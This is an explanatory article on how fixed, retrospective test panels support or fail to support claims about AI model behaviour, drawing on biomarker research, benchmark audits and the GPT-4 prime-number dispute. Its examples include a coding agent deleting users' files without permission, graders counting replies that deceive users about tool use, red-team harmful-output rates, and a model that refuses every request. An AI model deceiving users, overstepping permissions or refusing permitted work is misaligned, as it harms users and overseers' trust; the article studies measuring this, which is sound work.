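# Fixed-panel retrospective analyses as evidence about AI model behaviour

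## What a fixed-panel retrospective analysis is

A fixed-panel retrospective analysis is a study of AI model behaviour that uses an existing set of test questions, past cases or transcripts (the panel) and keeps that set unchanged throughout. Many claims about language models are based on such analyses, including a company's report that its new model beats the old one on a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) or a safety team's count of how often a model deceived users in last month's conversations. Much of the vocabulary comes from medical researchers, who worked with stored records and tissue long before anyone tested chatbots.

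### The basic terms

An *item* is one unit that a researcher gives to a model or examines afterwards, such as an exam question, a coding task, a medical case, an invented scenario or the transcript of a whole conversation. A *fixed panel* is a set of items, and often models, that the researcher does not redraw during the analysis.

Suppose an analyst has 200 stored transcripts of a coding agent (a model that writes and runs code on its own) and wants to know how often the agent deleted files without permission. Each transcript is an item, and the 200 together are the panel. If she drew 200 new transcripts every week, the panel would no longer be fixed, even if she counted deletions the same way.

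Her study is a *retrospective analysis* because she chose her question after the transcripts existed. In a *prospective test*, the researcher chooses the question, the method and the criterion for success before the data exist. For example, the analyst could write down today what counts as a deletion and predict that the agent will delete files without permission in fewer than 2 sessions out of 100, then test the prediction on next month's sessions.

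An *experimental comparison* is one in which the researcher assigns the conditions. The analyst would run one if she gave the agent the same 200 tasks twice, once with an instruction never to delete files and once without it. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a real example. In one of the paper's panels, the model Opus 5 received the same forty engineering problems about beams, twenty flawed and twenty valid, under each of five prompts. It rejected 8 of the 20 flawed problems under one prompt and 19 under a version that stated the relevant limit, with no false alarms on the valid problems under either. Although the problems stayed the same, this was an experiment because the researchers assigned the prompts.

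The *target population* is the set of items, models or uses that the researcher wants the conclusion to apply to. It is rarely the panel itself. The analyst with the 200 transcripts presumably cares about the agent's sessions in general or about the next version of the agent, which are different target populations.

### Three questions behind one word

People often judge a study by calling it "retrospective", which combines three questions that need separate answers: whether the items stayed fixed, whether the researcher chose the analysis before or after seeing the results, and whether the researcher assigned the conditions or only observed them.

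In *Use of Archived Specimens in Evaluation of Prognostic and Predictive Biomarkers*, Simon, Paik and Hayes (2009) discussed tumour biomarkers, which are measurable traits of a tumour that help a doctor predict the course of the disease or choose a treatment. Biomedical scientists learn early on that prospective studies are better than retrospective ones, and Simon and colleagues thought that this lesson often confuses "retrospective" with "observational". In an epidemiological case–control study, researchers start with people who are already ill and look back at their exposures, while in a cohort study they can follow people forward in time. The researchers don't assign the exposure in either design, and Simon and colleagues considered this the most serious limitation of such studies, whether retrospective or prospective.

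The reverse combination also exists. Several randomised trials had tested two antibody drugs, cetuximab and panitumumab, on patients with advanced colorectal cancer. Preliminary studies suggested that the drugs worked only in patients whose tumours had no mutation in the KRAS gene, and researchers then checked this on tissue kept from large randomised trials. They were asking a new question about old tissue, but the trials had assigned the treatments at random. In an article that also revises a scale of evidence levels for such work, Simon and colleagues call this kind of study "prospective–retrospective", provided that the researchers write the full analysis plan before they test any of the stored tissue. They use "retrospective" alone, as a criticism, for studies of convenience samples, in which researchers test whatever specimens are available with no plan for whom to include or where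 to set the cut-off.

A study that reuses data from a randomised trial can still be observational. The Physicians' Health Study was a randomised trial of aspirin and carotene, and researchers later used its data to show that people with a certain mutation in the factor V gene had more venous thrombosis. That later analysis was observational because nobody had assigned the mutation. The example comes from the EQUATOR Network's *4. Study design*, a page of the STROBE guideline on how to report observational studies. The page also advises authors not to call a study simply "prospective" or "retrospective", because people use these terms in different ways. Some epidemiologists treat "prospective" as another word for a cohort study. Others go by whether the data came before or after the idea for the study, and a third group goes by whether the information about exposure already existed when the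 researchers picked their cases. The page recommends that authors instead say exactly how and when they collected the data.

That is good advice for AI research too, but researchers mostly don't follow it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests.

Their audit combined a plan made in advance with purely observational data. They publicly registered their hypotheses and methods (preregistration) and searched a database of scholarly papers. The search found 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 met their inclusion rules. The data were observational because these papers were already out and their writers had chosen which model to test.

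Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, also assigned no conditions, and they drew their categories from the cases themselves. They reviewed 28 documented cases of AI systems in use, in fields such as education, healthcare and law, and identified three recurring kinds of failure. In one, a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis missed 67% of sepsis cases, though it had looked strong in internal validation.

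The clearest AI example of all three questions at once is an experiment by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. P-hacking means trying one analysis choice after another until the wanted result appears. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can do this very easily, by rewording the prompt or changing the settings and running it again. Thomas and colleagues built two tasks in which the wanted result was false by construction:

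- The model sorted 100 scientific peer reviews into human-written and AI-written. All the reviews dated from 2020, before the public had chatbots, so the true share of AI-written reviews was taken as zero.
- The model compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and said which day was lower in calories. No diet or other intervention had taken place between the two days, and the later day was lower about half the time.

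They ran 11 configurations, meaning combinations of prompt wording and settings, on 14 models that were already out. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. On March 25, 2026, they registered the whole procedure, including a rule for which future models would qualify. The first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven task-and-configuration combinations had given a false result on the last model released before the registration, and one of them did so again on Grok 4.20.

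| Study | Items | When the researchers settled the analysis | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 14 existing models | The same 100 per task | Not yet final; these runs were the pilot | Assigned |
| Thomas and colleagues, Grok 4.20 | The same 100 per task | Before the model was out | Assigned |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 existing papers | In a registered plan, on papers already published | Observed |
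| Mondal and Bhardwaj | 28 existing cases | In the course of studying the cases | Observed |

Thomas and colleagues kept the same design in both phases and changed only the timing. The Grok 4.20 run is a prospective test on an old panel, because the reviews and diaries had existed for years but the answers that would settle the question did not yet exist.

A confirmatory analysis tests a claim that the researcher fixed in advance, using a method also fixed in advance. An exploratory analysis searches the data for claims that might be worth testing. Thomas and colleagues call only their Grok 4.20 run confirmatory, and describe their follow-up runs on five later models as exploratory. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) is openly exploratory, since its measures and its four types of processing came from the same data that they describe. Its only confirmatory part is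 a replication of an earlier finding.

### Forms the design takes

The form that takes the fewest resources is rescoring stored outputs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a cutoff date and asked for up to five research ideas. A judge model then checked the ideas against the papers that appeared afterwards. With 52 topics and 12 monthly cutoffs, they had 624 items. Two judge models scored the same stored predictions, so only the scorer changed, and the scores differed substantially for one of the forecasting systems.

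The most familiar form is probably running new models on an old benchmark, where the questions stay the same as more models are tested. For example, NIST, the US standards institute, illustrated a statistical method in its report AI 800-3 with results from 22 language models on three existing benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam-style questions in many languages).

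A researcher can also replay past cases with a different model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They picked a user message at random, kept only the conversation up to that point, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then labelled the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

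Williams and colleagues ran the analysis retrospectively for three earlier releases. For GPT-5.4, they froze their predictions before looking at the held-out measurements from real use, and they call this forecast "outcome-blinded", which is suitably careful wording. The forecast falls a little short of a strictly prospective test because the frozen predictions included a pipeline change made after GPT-5.4's release. The team had not seen the results, but some of the conversations behind them may well have already existed.

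The same project also analysed a closed set of transcripts. To find out how often the released models misbehaved in actual use, the team ran its graders over stored conversations. The grader labelled the last reply in each conversation as the user had received it, with nothing regenerated. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Each stored reply came from whichever model was in service at the time, with the system prompt and tools it had then, whereas in the replay the researchers chose which model answered a given user.

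### Why the design is so common

The most obvious reason is cost. An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark doesn't have to write questions or recruit experts to answer them, and if a program does the grading, another run costs little more than the computing time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers guidance for outside evaluators who work with pre-existing tests and notes that they are often short of resources. The Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, expects automated evaluations to be among the first that a new evaluator runs.

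The other advantage is that every model answers the same questions. If model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 80 of the same 100, the gap cannot be due to B getting easier questions. Other people can also repeat the run, and anyone new to the benchmark can check their results against published ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring rules should always be the same across models but prompts need not be, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do. Two models can therefore get the same questions with different instructions, so readers need to know whether the questions, the instructions or both were held constant.

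New models also come out much faster than academic papers. Thomas and colleagues counted 20 qualifying models from four companies between August 7, 2025 and May 27, 2026. For a study registered on a random day in that period, the median wait for the next qualifying model would have been 10.3 days. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of general ability, to compare the models in each paper with the best model available when the tests took place. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers give no test date, so that figure relies on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and whose model has a score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

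Cancer researchers had the same problem over a longer period. Two large trials of gene-based tests for breast cancer, MINDACT in Europe and TAILORx in North America, each needed many thousands of patients and nearly a decade from first enrolment to the first expected results. Simon and colleagues warned that the tests might be obsolete by then, which is partly why they turned to stored tissue.

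## Stating the claim, and which claims a fixed panel can support

The first step is to write down the claim, because the same stored results can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another that sounds similar. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces the check to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes criteria, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from constructs, which are abstract and can't be measured directly, such as intelligence. A high arithmetic score is decent evidence that people can use a model as a calculator, but little evidence that the model is intelligent. According to the guide, companies often make this kind of leap from a criterion to a construct, for example from scores on GPQA's multiple-choice science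 questions to claims about "reasoning".

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. An analyst working with stored items can still write down the claim before counting.

### Eight kinds of claim

Suppose the analyst with 200 stored transcripts of a coding agent finds unauthorised deletions in 6 of them. The table lists eight claims that she or a colleague might want to make, roughly in order of how much support each needs.

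| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| A behaviour occurred at least once | "In this session, the agent deleted a user's files without permission." |
| A rate on this panel | "It did so in 6 of these 200 sessions." |
| A difference between models on this panel | "On the same 200 tasks, agent A did so 6 times and agent B 15 times." |
| The effect of an assigned change on these items | "An instruction never to delete files cut the count on these tasks from 6 to 1." |
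| A rate on similar items | "It does so in about 3% of sessions like these." |
| A claim about a class of models | "Coding agents delete files without permission." |
| A disposition | "The agent is careless with users' files." |
| An effect in real use | "Customers who use the agent lose more files than customers who don't." |

To claim that a deletion happened, an analyst needs one transcript that is genuine and that she has read correctly. It doesn't matter how she found it. Even if she opened only the sessions in which the user got angry, the deletion would still have happened.

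The analyst finds the rate on the panel by counting. She has to apply one definition of an unauthorised deletion to every transcript and report any transcripts she could not score. If she does, her rate of 6 in 200 has no sampling error because it describes only these 200 sessions, though she may still have mislabelled some. If she ran the tasks again, she would be estimating what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, the expected score on exactly these items, because a model's output varies from run to run.

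A comparison between two models requires testing both on the same items and scoring them by the same rule. Missing results can easily break this condition. If agent B crashed on the 40 hardest tasks, its count covers only the 160 easier ones, and a fair comparison uses only those 160 for both agents.

Measuring the effect of a prompt edit requires an experimental comparison. Some stored transcripts may contain an instruction never to delete files, but users who write such an instruction probably differ from those who don't in what they ask for and what they have to lose. An analyst who assigns the instruction herself has to keep everything else equal and check that each version of the prompt reached the model. The tasks don't have to be typical, since each one is compared with itself across versions of the prompt, but the result holds only for these tasks, just as the effect of stating the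 limit to Opus 5 held for those forty beam problems.

She can estimate a rate on similar items (NIST's generalized accuracy) only if the 200 sessions are a random draw from the sessions she wants to describe, or if she knows how the 200 differ from those sessions and can correct for it. A claim about coding agents as a class has the same requirement for the agents, so one agent is not enough.

A disposition is a stable tendency across situations, so evidence for one has to come from situations that differ in ways that might matter, such as the wording of the request or whether the agent could tell it was in a test. The analyst also has to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as ambiguous instructions. A panel can help if its designers included that variety. In Stanford HAI's terms, the deletion is a criterion and the carelessness is a construct. Standard guidance is of little help here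 because the International Network's document deals mostly with capability tests and leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

To establish an effect in real use, someone has to measure the outcome there, which in this case is the number of files customers lost. Researchers can use a fixed panel to predict that number, but the prediction is only as good as the panel's resemblance to real use.

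### Existence proofs and generalizable claims

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist that separates the claims at the top of this list from those below. The researcher answers its three questions in writing, and a reviewer then checks the answers.

1. Do any of the main results state, imply or depend on the generalizability of a model's behaviour?
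2. If so, is the system clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for others to examine?
3. Is there enough information about the model to justify the claim?

A researcher can answer "no" to the first question, and skip the other two, if the paper claims only that at least one model "behaved in a specific way at one specific time". The answer is "yes" if the paper also claims that the behaviour could be expected to happen again. This includes implicit generalizations, and Michaelov and colleagues give the example of attributing a capacity or trait to a model. So "the agent is careless" is a generalization even without a word like "usually" or "always", while "the agent deleted the files" is an existence proof. The checklist doesn't mention plain counts of past events, such as "It did so in 6 of these 200 sessions". Such a count is presumably an existence proof too, as long as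 the analyst keeps to the past tense and readers don't take it as a forecast.

It is hard to answer "yes" to the second question for any model that researchers can reach only through a chat window or an API. The company may change the model, the hidden instructions or the filters without telling anyone, and researchers can't separate the language model from the rest of the product. Michaelov and colleagues accept a "no" if the paper gives a strong reason, such as that it studies how people interact with a widely used product. They also think it appropriate to study current products when the subject is possible harm, because merely showing that a harmful behaviour exists can matter immediately.

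For the third question, how much information is enough depends on the aim. The model's text output may be enough for a score on a particular dataset. A claim that a model has a general capability or a systematic bias usually needs the probabilities the model gives to different continuations, and sometimes the training data as well. One of the paper's examples is a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. Knowing whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water" is more informative about whether its text respects the physical world than seeing only its most probable answer. Most closed models don't provide these probabilities, and a stored transcript includes them only if somebody saved them at the time.

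### Existence, absence and the rule of three

One confirmed deletion proves that the agent can delete files without permission. Clean transcripts can put an upper limit on how often it does so, but no number of them can prove that it never will, because an agent that did it very rarely would probably also produce a clean record.

Suppose that the agent deletes files in a share p of all sessions, and that the analyst draws n sessions independently at random. The chance that none of them contains a deletion is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual threshold, a clean record becomes implausible when this chance falls below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 therefore gives the 95% upper bound on p after a clean record, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this bound is close to 3/n when n is larger than about 30, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For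 300 independent draws with no deletions, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the rule of three gives 1%.

The bound falls to 0.1% with 3,000 clean sessions and to 0.01% with 30,000, but it never reaches zero. Even a low bound can allow a lot of harm. If customers run the agent 100,000 times a day and it deletes files in just under 1% of sessions, that is almost 1,000 sessions a day.

The exception is a sample that includes nearly everything. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which no one reports a burglary. The absence of reports is much better evidence if 99% of the residents answered than if 10% did. Similarly, an analyst who reads all 200 transcripts and finds no deletions has shown that there were none in those 200, provided she would have recognised one.

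She would also be wrong to read the bound as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how this happens with medicines. When a side effect that nobody saw in the trials turns up after the drug is on sale, regulatory guidance has companies use the rule of three to assign it a frequency. This official frequency can be higher than the true one.

The rule also assumes that the analyst would have noticed the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical studies, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the analyst's grader catches only half of all deletions, detecting none in 300 sessions gives a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

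*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) shows how much the upper bound on a violation rate depends on which units are treated as independent. The paper covers 456 runs of an agent on 114 tasks, and the agent never broke one particular rule. Runs on the same task tend to resemble each other, so the paper's bound of 2.6% treats the tasks as the independent units. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the bound to 0.66%, which the paper calls optimistic. The agent also never broke a rule to check usage before refuelling in 181 runs, but in one of them it checked the usage and then refuelled contrary to its own reading. The bound applies to the rule as worded, which may be narrower than the behaviour that people are worried about.

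The rule of three doesn't give a valid bound when the items are not a random sample of use. Suppose that an agent deletes files only when the disk is nearly full. The disk is nearly full in 1 session out of 20, and the agent deletes something in half of those sessions, so the true rate is 2.5%. If the 300 items come from a benchmark in which the disk always starts empty, none of them will show a deletion, and the rule will give an upper bound of 1%, which is too low. With 3,000 items from the same benchmark, the bound drops to 0.1%, and the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The calculation is correct for sessions with an empty disk, but she can't tell from it that other sessions are different.

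Many safety panels are unrepresentative in the opposite direction, because people wrote the items to provoke bad behaviour. An agent with a clean record on such items may well do even better in ordinary sessions, but that depends on whether the item writers thought of the right provocations. In the example, somebody would have had to think of a full disk.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how strong a clean record and a single harmful output each are as evidence in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. The paper compares two hypotheses, that the model produces harmful output at rate p or at half that rate, using a benchmark of 520 trials. If p is 1 in 100, a clean record, meaning no harmful output in any trial, is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence. If p is 1 in 1,000,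 the ratio is only 1.3, and for 1 in 100,000 it is 1.003, so the clean record is almost no evidence. But one harmful output favours the higher rate by almost 2 to 1 when p is 1 in 100,000.

A single harmful output doesn't always count against the model. If the harmful-output rate p were 1 in 100, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so finding just one is evidence that the rate is lower than that. It still proves that the model can produce such an output.

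### Rescoring old outputs: the dispute over emergent abilities

Reanalysing stored results works best when the question is about the analysis itself. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the conclusion must come from the analysis.

The best-known example is the dispute over emergent abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined these as abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have, and that therefore could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Published charts showed scores that stayed low across several model sizes and then rose sharply. People working on AI safety took notice because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

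*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long (tokens are small chunks of text, here single digits) and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p⁵. As models get larger and p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, this accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. The average number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The independence assumption isn't true, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

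"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how outputs are scored. It used four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When outputs were scored by accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

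"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had less data for other models. It examined a list of emergent abilities that a researcher had labelled by hand on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules. Both rules are all-or-nothing. One checks whether the output matches the target exactly, and the other checks whether the correct option gets the highest probability. The outputs of one model family, LaMDA, were public, so the paper rescored them using the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities. The jumps disappeared there too. Families such as PaLM 1 and Gopher couldn't be tested this way, because the models could not be queried and their outputs were not available.

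Schaeffer and colleagues needed new data to test one of their predictions. If the theory was right, the small GPT-3 models should have had low but nonzero accuracy. A test of 100 sums is too short to measure an accuracy of 0.1%, so they generated more test items and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

This evidence best supports a claim about the effect of a change that researchers make while holding the items fixed, in this case that switching the scoring rule for these outputs removes the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't go much further than that. They wrote that some of the claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, but that the paper should not be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities, a claim that would have required proving an absence.

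Others have since found jumps in performance that remain when the metric changes. The main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), used checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save during training. It scored them on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by accuracy, by the Brier score and by the probability the model gave the correct answer. On all three metrics, performance improved markedly only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This contradicts the earlier paper less directly than it might seem to, because the earlier paper plots performance against model size rather than loss. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports, the 2024 paper also proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher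 loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measures, as Schaeffer and colleagues advised, and still reports discontinuities. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others. One kind that remains appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points and the results fall into two separate groups. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) largely agrees, and considers it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Rescoring old outputs can't answer that question, so the later work had to examine training runs and the inside of models.

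### Auditing stored results

The same method can test a study's own conclusions. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) first gave eight open models the same task several times: read a prompt and list its parts, such as its rules and conditions. Sarkar measured reproducibility as the overlap between the lists from two identical calls, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The models' averages ranged from 0.96 to 0.39, which gave a neat ranking. Sarkar then audited seven claims and assumptions behind the study, and only one remained strongly supported.

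| Claim or assumption | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss:120b is the least reproducible model | Supported: it stayed last in 99% of resamples |
| minimax-m2.1 is the most reproducible model | Not supported: it stayed first in only 68% |
| The ranking doesn't depend on how one merges repeated measurements | Another reasonable rule changed four of the eight rows |
| Results settle down after a certain number of runs | This held for 50 or 80 of 98 model–prompt pairs, depending on the reading of one setting |
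| DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models are inaccessible | Withdrawn: a 60-second time limit in Sarkar's software may have been the cause |
| A stable list is a correct list | Not supported: the most stable models are not always the most accurate |
| Other people can run the study again | No: the provider had retired four of the eight models within ten weeks |

Sarkar resampled the prompts with replacement 10,000 times and re-sorted the models each time. The order of the top two models was unstable, which is unsurprising because the top model's average came from only 3 prompts and the runner-up's from 22. The merging problem arose because Sarkar had collected the data in several rounds and had measured some pairs more than once. One merging rule kept the round with the larger budget and the other kept the earliest. Although the outputs were the same, the share of pairs with identical lists was 27.6%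 under the first rule and 20.5% under the second.

Sarkar also corrected a comparison between two MiniMax models, which had scored 0.96 and 0.70. The models had only two prompts in common, and both models scored perfectly on those, so the whole gap came from the prompts they did not share.

Sarkar also considers whether larger models are less reproducible. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model scored 0.39 and the smaller one 0.77 on the 18 prompts that both completed. In the Mistral family, the larger model did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance, and the MiniMax comparison was inconclusive. Sarkar concludes that scaling up a family *can* make it much less reproducible, since one clear instance is enough to show this, but that three families with only one informative result don't support the general claim.

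Sarkar reports finding all of these failures without new data. That is true of the measurements, but Sarkar had to query the provider again to learn which models were no longer available. The audit was possible because Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs. Even so, nobody can now establish why DeepSeek's model failed, since it no longer exists on that service. This also weakens Michaelov and colleagues' suggestion that cheap hosting services for open models solve the problem of changing versions. Sarkar used such a service and could not verify which version of a model had produced an output.

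*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) found errors in an archived pilot study but could not correct them from the records. The pilot had compared two prompts, A and B, for writing reports on chest X-rays. Five families of models that accept images and text were to report on 30 X-ray studies under both prompts, for a total of 300 reports. Kozłowski examined the code, image files, logs and published archive without running any model again.

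Three of the 300 reports were empty or missing, although the log listed two as successful. Because of a bug, all 60 Claude calls labelled A or B had used a third prompt, C. Four X-rays had reached the models with black and white reversed, and the 30 studies came from only 28 patients. A second language model had converted the reports into labels, and nobody had checked the labels against human readers.

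The statistics were wrong as well. The original analysis had deleted missing results separately for each model and prompt, then lined up the rest by position, so after the first gap it compared different X-rays or different findings. Kozłowski matched the results properly, which left 369 complete cases out of 420. Cochran's Q, a statistic for whether several conditions differ on the same yes-or-no items, rose from 154.73 to 182.29. The higher value appears to strengthen the evidence for a difference, but two of the ten conditions were still mislabelled.

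Kozłowski classifies a study's flaws by what a reanalysis can do about them. A reanalysis can correct an arithmetic error if the inputs survive. If the measurement or the denominator is flawed, an analyst can sometimes still describe what the records contain, without claiming that they mean what the study intended. If the treatment never took place, there is nothing to reanalyse. The 60 Claude calls can show how much the reports vary under one prompt, but they contain no information about how A compares with B.

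Kozłowski reviewed seven claims and withdrew five, including the ranking of the models and the claim that one prompt reduced hallucinations. The recalculated statistics stand only as a description of the archived labels. Only the claim that the audit found these discrepancies is retained in full. Kozłowski made these judgements alone, and outsiders can't recompute the figures because the patient data are confidential.

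Kozłowski declined to rank the models on the 330 complete cases that would have remained after dropping the faulty images and the Claude results. The exclusions would have been made after the defects were known, the labels would still have been unchecked, and the analysis would have been a new, unplanned experiment.

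## Checking how the items were chosen and what the models already knew

The faults that Kozłowski found arose while the radiology pilot was running. A study that runs as planned can still mislead because of which items went into the panel or because the models had already been exposed to the answers.

### Panels with only one kind of answer

In the summer of 2023, many users believed ChatGPT was getting worse, and a new study seemed to confirm it. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

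All 500 numbers in the panel were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the correct answer was therefore always "yes". They gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. Each was the product of two primes, neither below 30, so that a model couldn't use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the models actually tested for divisors. The March GPT-4 would list the possible factors, state that none divided the number, and conclude that it was prime.

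Because every item on the panel was prime, a change in a model's default answer showed up as a collapse in accuracy. If a share s of the items are primes, and a model is right on a share a of the primes and a share b of the composites, its accuracy is sa + (1 − s)b. When every item is prime, s is 1 and accuracy equals a. A model that always answers "prime" then scores 100%, and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. Both would score 50% on a panel with equal numbers of each.

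Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, which changed the results considerably.

| Model | 500 primes, March to June | 500 primes and 500 composites, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% to 2.4% | 84.0% to 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4% to 86.8% | 49.6% to 76.2% |

GPT-4's June score is about the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer. The revised paper's tables of given against correct answers show that it called nearly everything composite. But GPT-4's March score of 84% is well above 50%, which doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all four model versions were equally bad. If the March GPT-4 did as well on the primes as in the first version of the paper, it must have got about 70% of the composites right.

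The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. About 95% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 have a prime factor below 30, and Narayanan and Kapoor had tested the models on the other 5%, which are the hardest. If the revised panel included ordinary composites, the March model could have identified many of them by finding an easy factor such as 2 or 5. So GPT-4 does seem to have got worse at this task, but by much less than the first version suggested.

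That still doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. The June GPT-4 often ignored the instruction to think step by step and answered only yes or no, which Chen and colleagues say caused part of the drop. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor speculated that OpenAI might have fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further) after March on data with fewer primes, which would have changed its default answer.

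One news report misdescribed the panel. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...*, wrote that GPT-4 had correctly identified the number 17077 as prime 97.6% of the times it was asked. A panel like that would be one question repeated many times, and its results would apply only to 17077.

To check for this problem, an analyst can count how many items have each correct answer and work out what a model would score by always giving the same one. She should also report accuracy separately for each kind of item. This matters for safety panels, because on a panel of only dangerous requests, a model that refuses everything scores the same as one that refuses only dangerous requests. The Opus 5 experiment avoided this by making half of its beam problems valid.

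### Items chosen because a model failed them

Researchers often build a difficult panel by keeping the items that an existing model got wrong. Such a panel can be useful for comparing stronger models, but it misrepresents the model used to filter the items.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate items. The model cannot solve 600 of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 400. She runs the model once and keeps only the items it fails, which are the 600 impossible ones and about 200 of the others. The model's recorded score on these 800 items is 0%. If she runs the same model on them again, it will solve about 100, for a score of about 12.5%. If she had instead run a new version that was no better than the old one, she might have reported an improvement from 0% to 12.5%.

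Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The model failed those 200 items partly through bad luck, which won't necessarily repeat. The effect is smaller if the researcher keeps only items the model has failed more than once. With two failures required, about 700 items remain and the model scores 7.1% on the next run. With three, about 650 remain and it scores 3.8%. The effect also works in reverse, since a model that retries the 200 items it solved will solve only about 100 of them.

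Filtering on one model's failures also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose a second model also has a 50% chance on 400 items and no chance on the rest, but only 200 of its 400 are items the first model can sometimes solve. The two models are equally good on the full set, at 20% each. Filtering removes about half of the 200 shared items, which leaves about 300 items that the second model can sometimes solve. It scores about 150 out of 800, or 18.75%, against 12.5% for the first model.

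An analyst should find out which model's failures were used to choose the panel's items, then run that model again on the finished panel. The new score is the baseline for judging later versions of that model. The rerun doesn't make comparisons between different models fair. A fair comparison requires either the full set of candidate items or items chosen without looking at either model's results.

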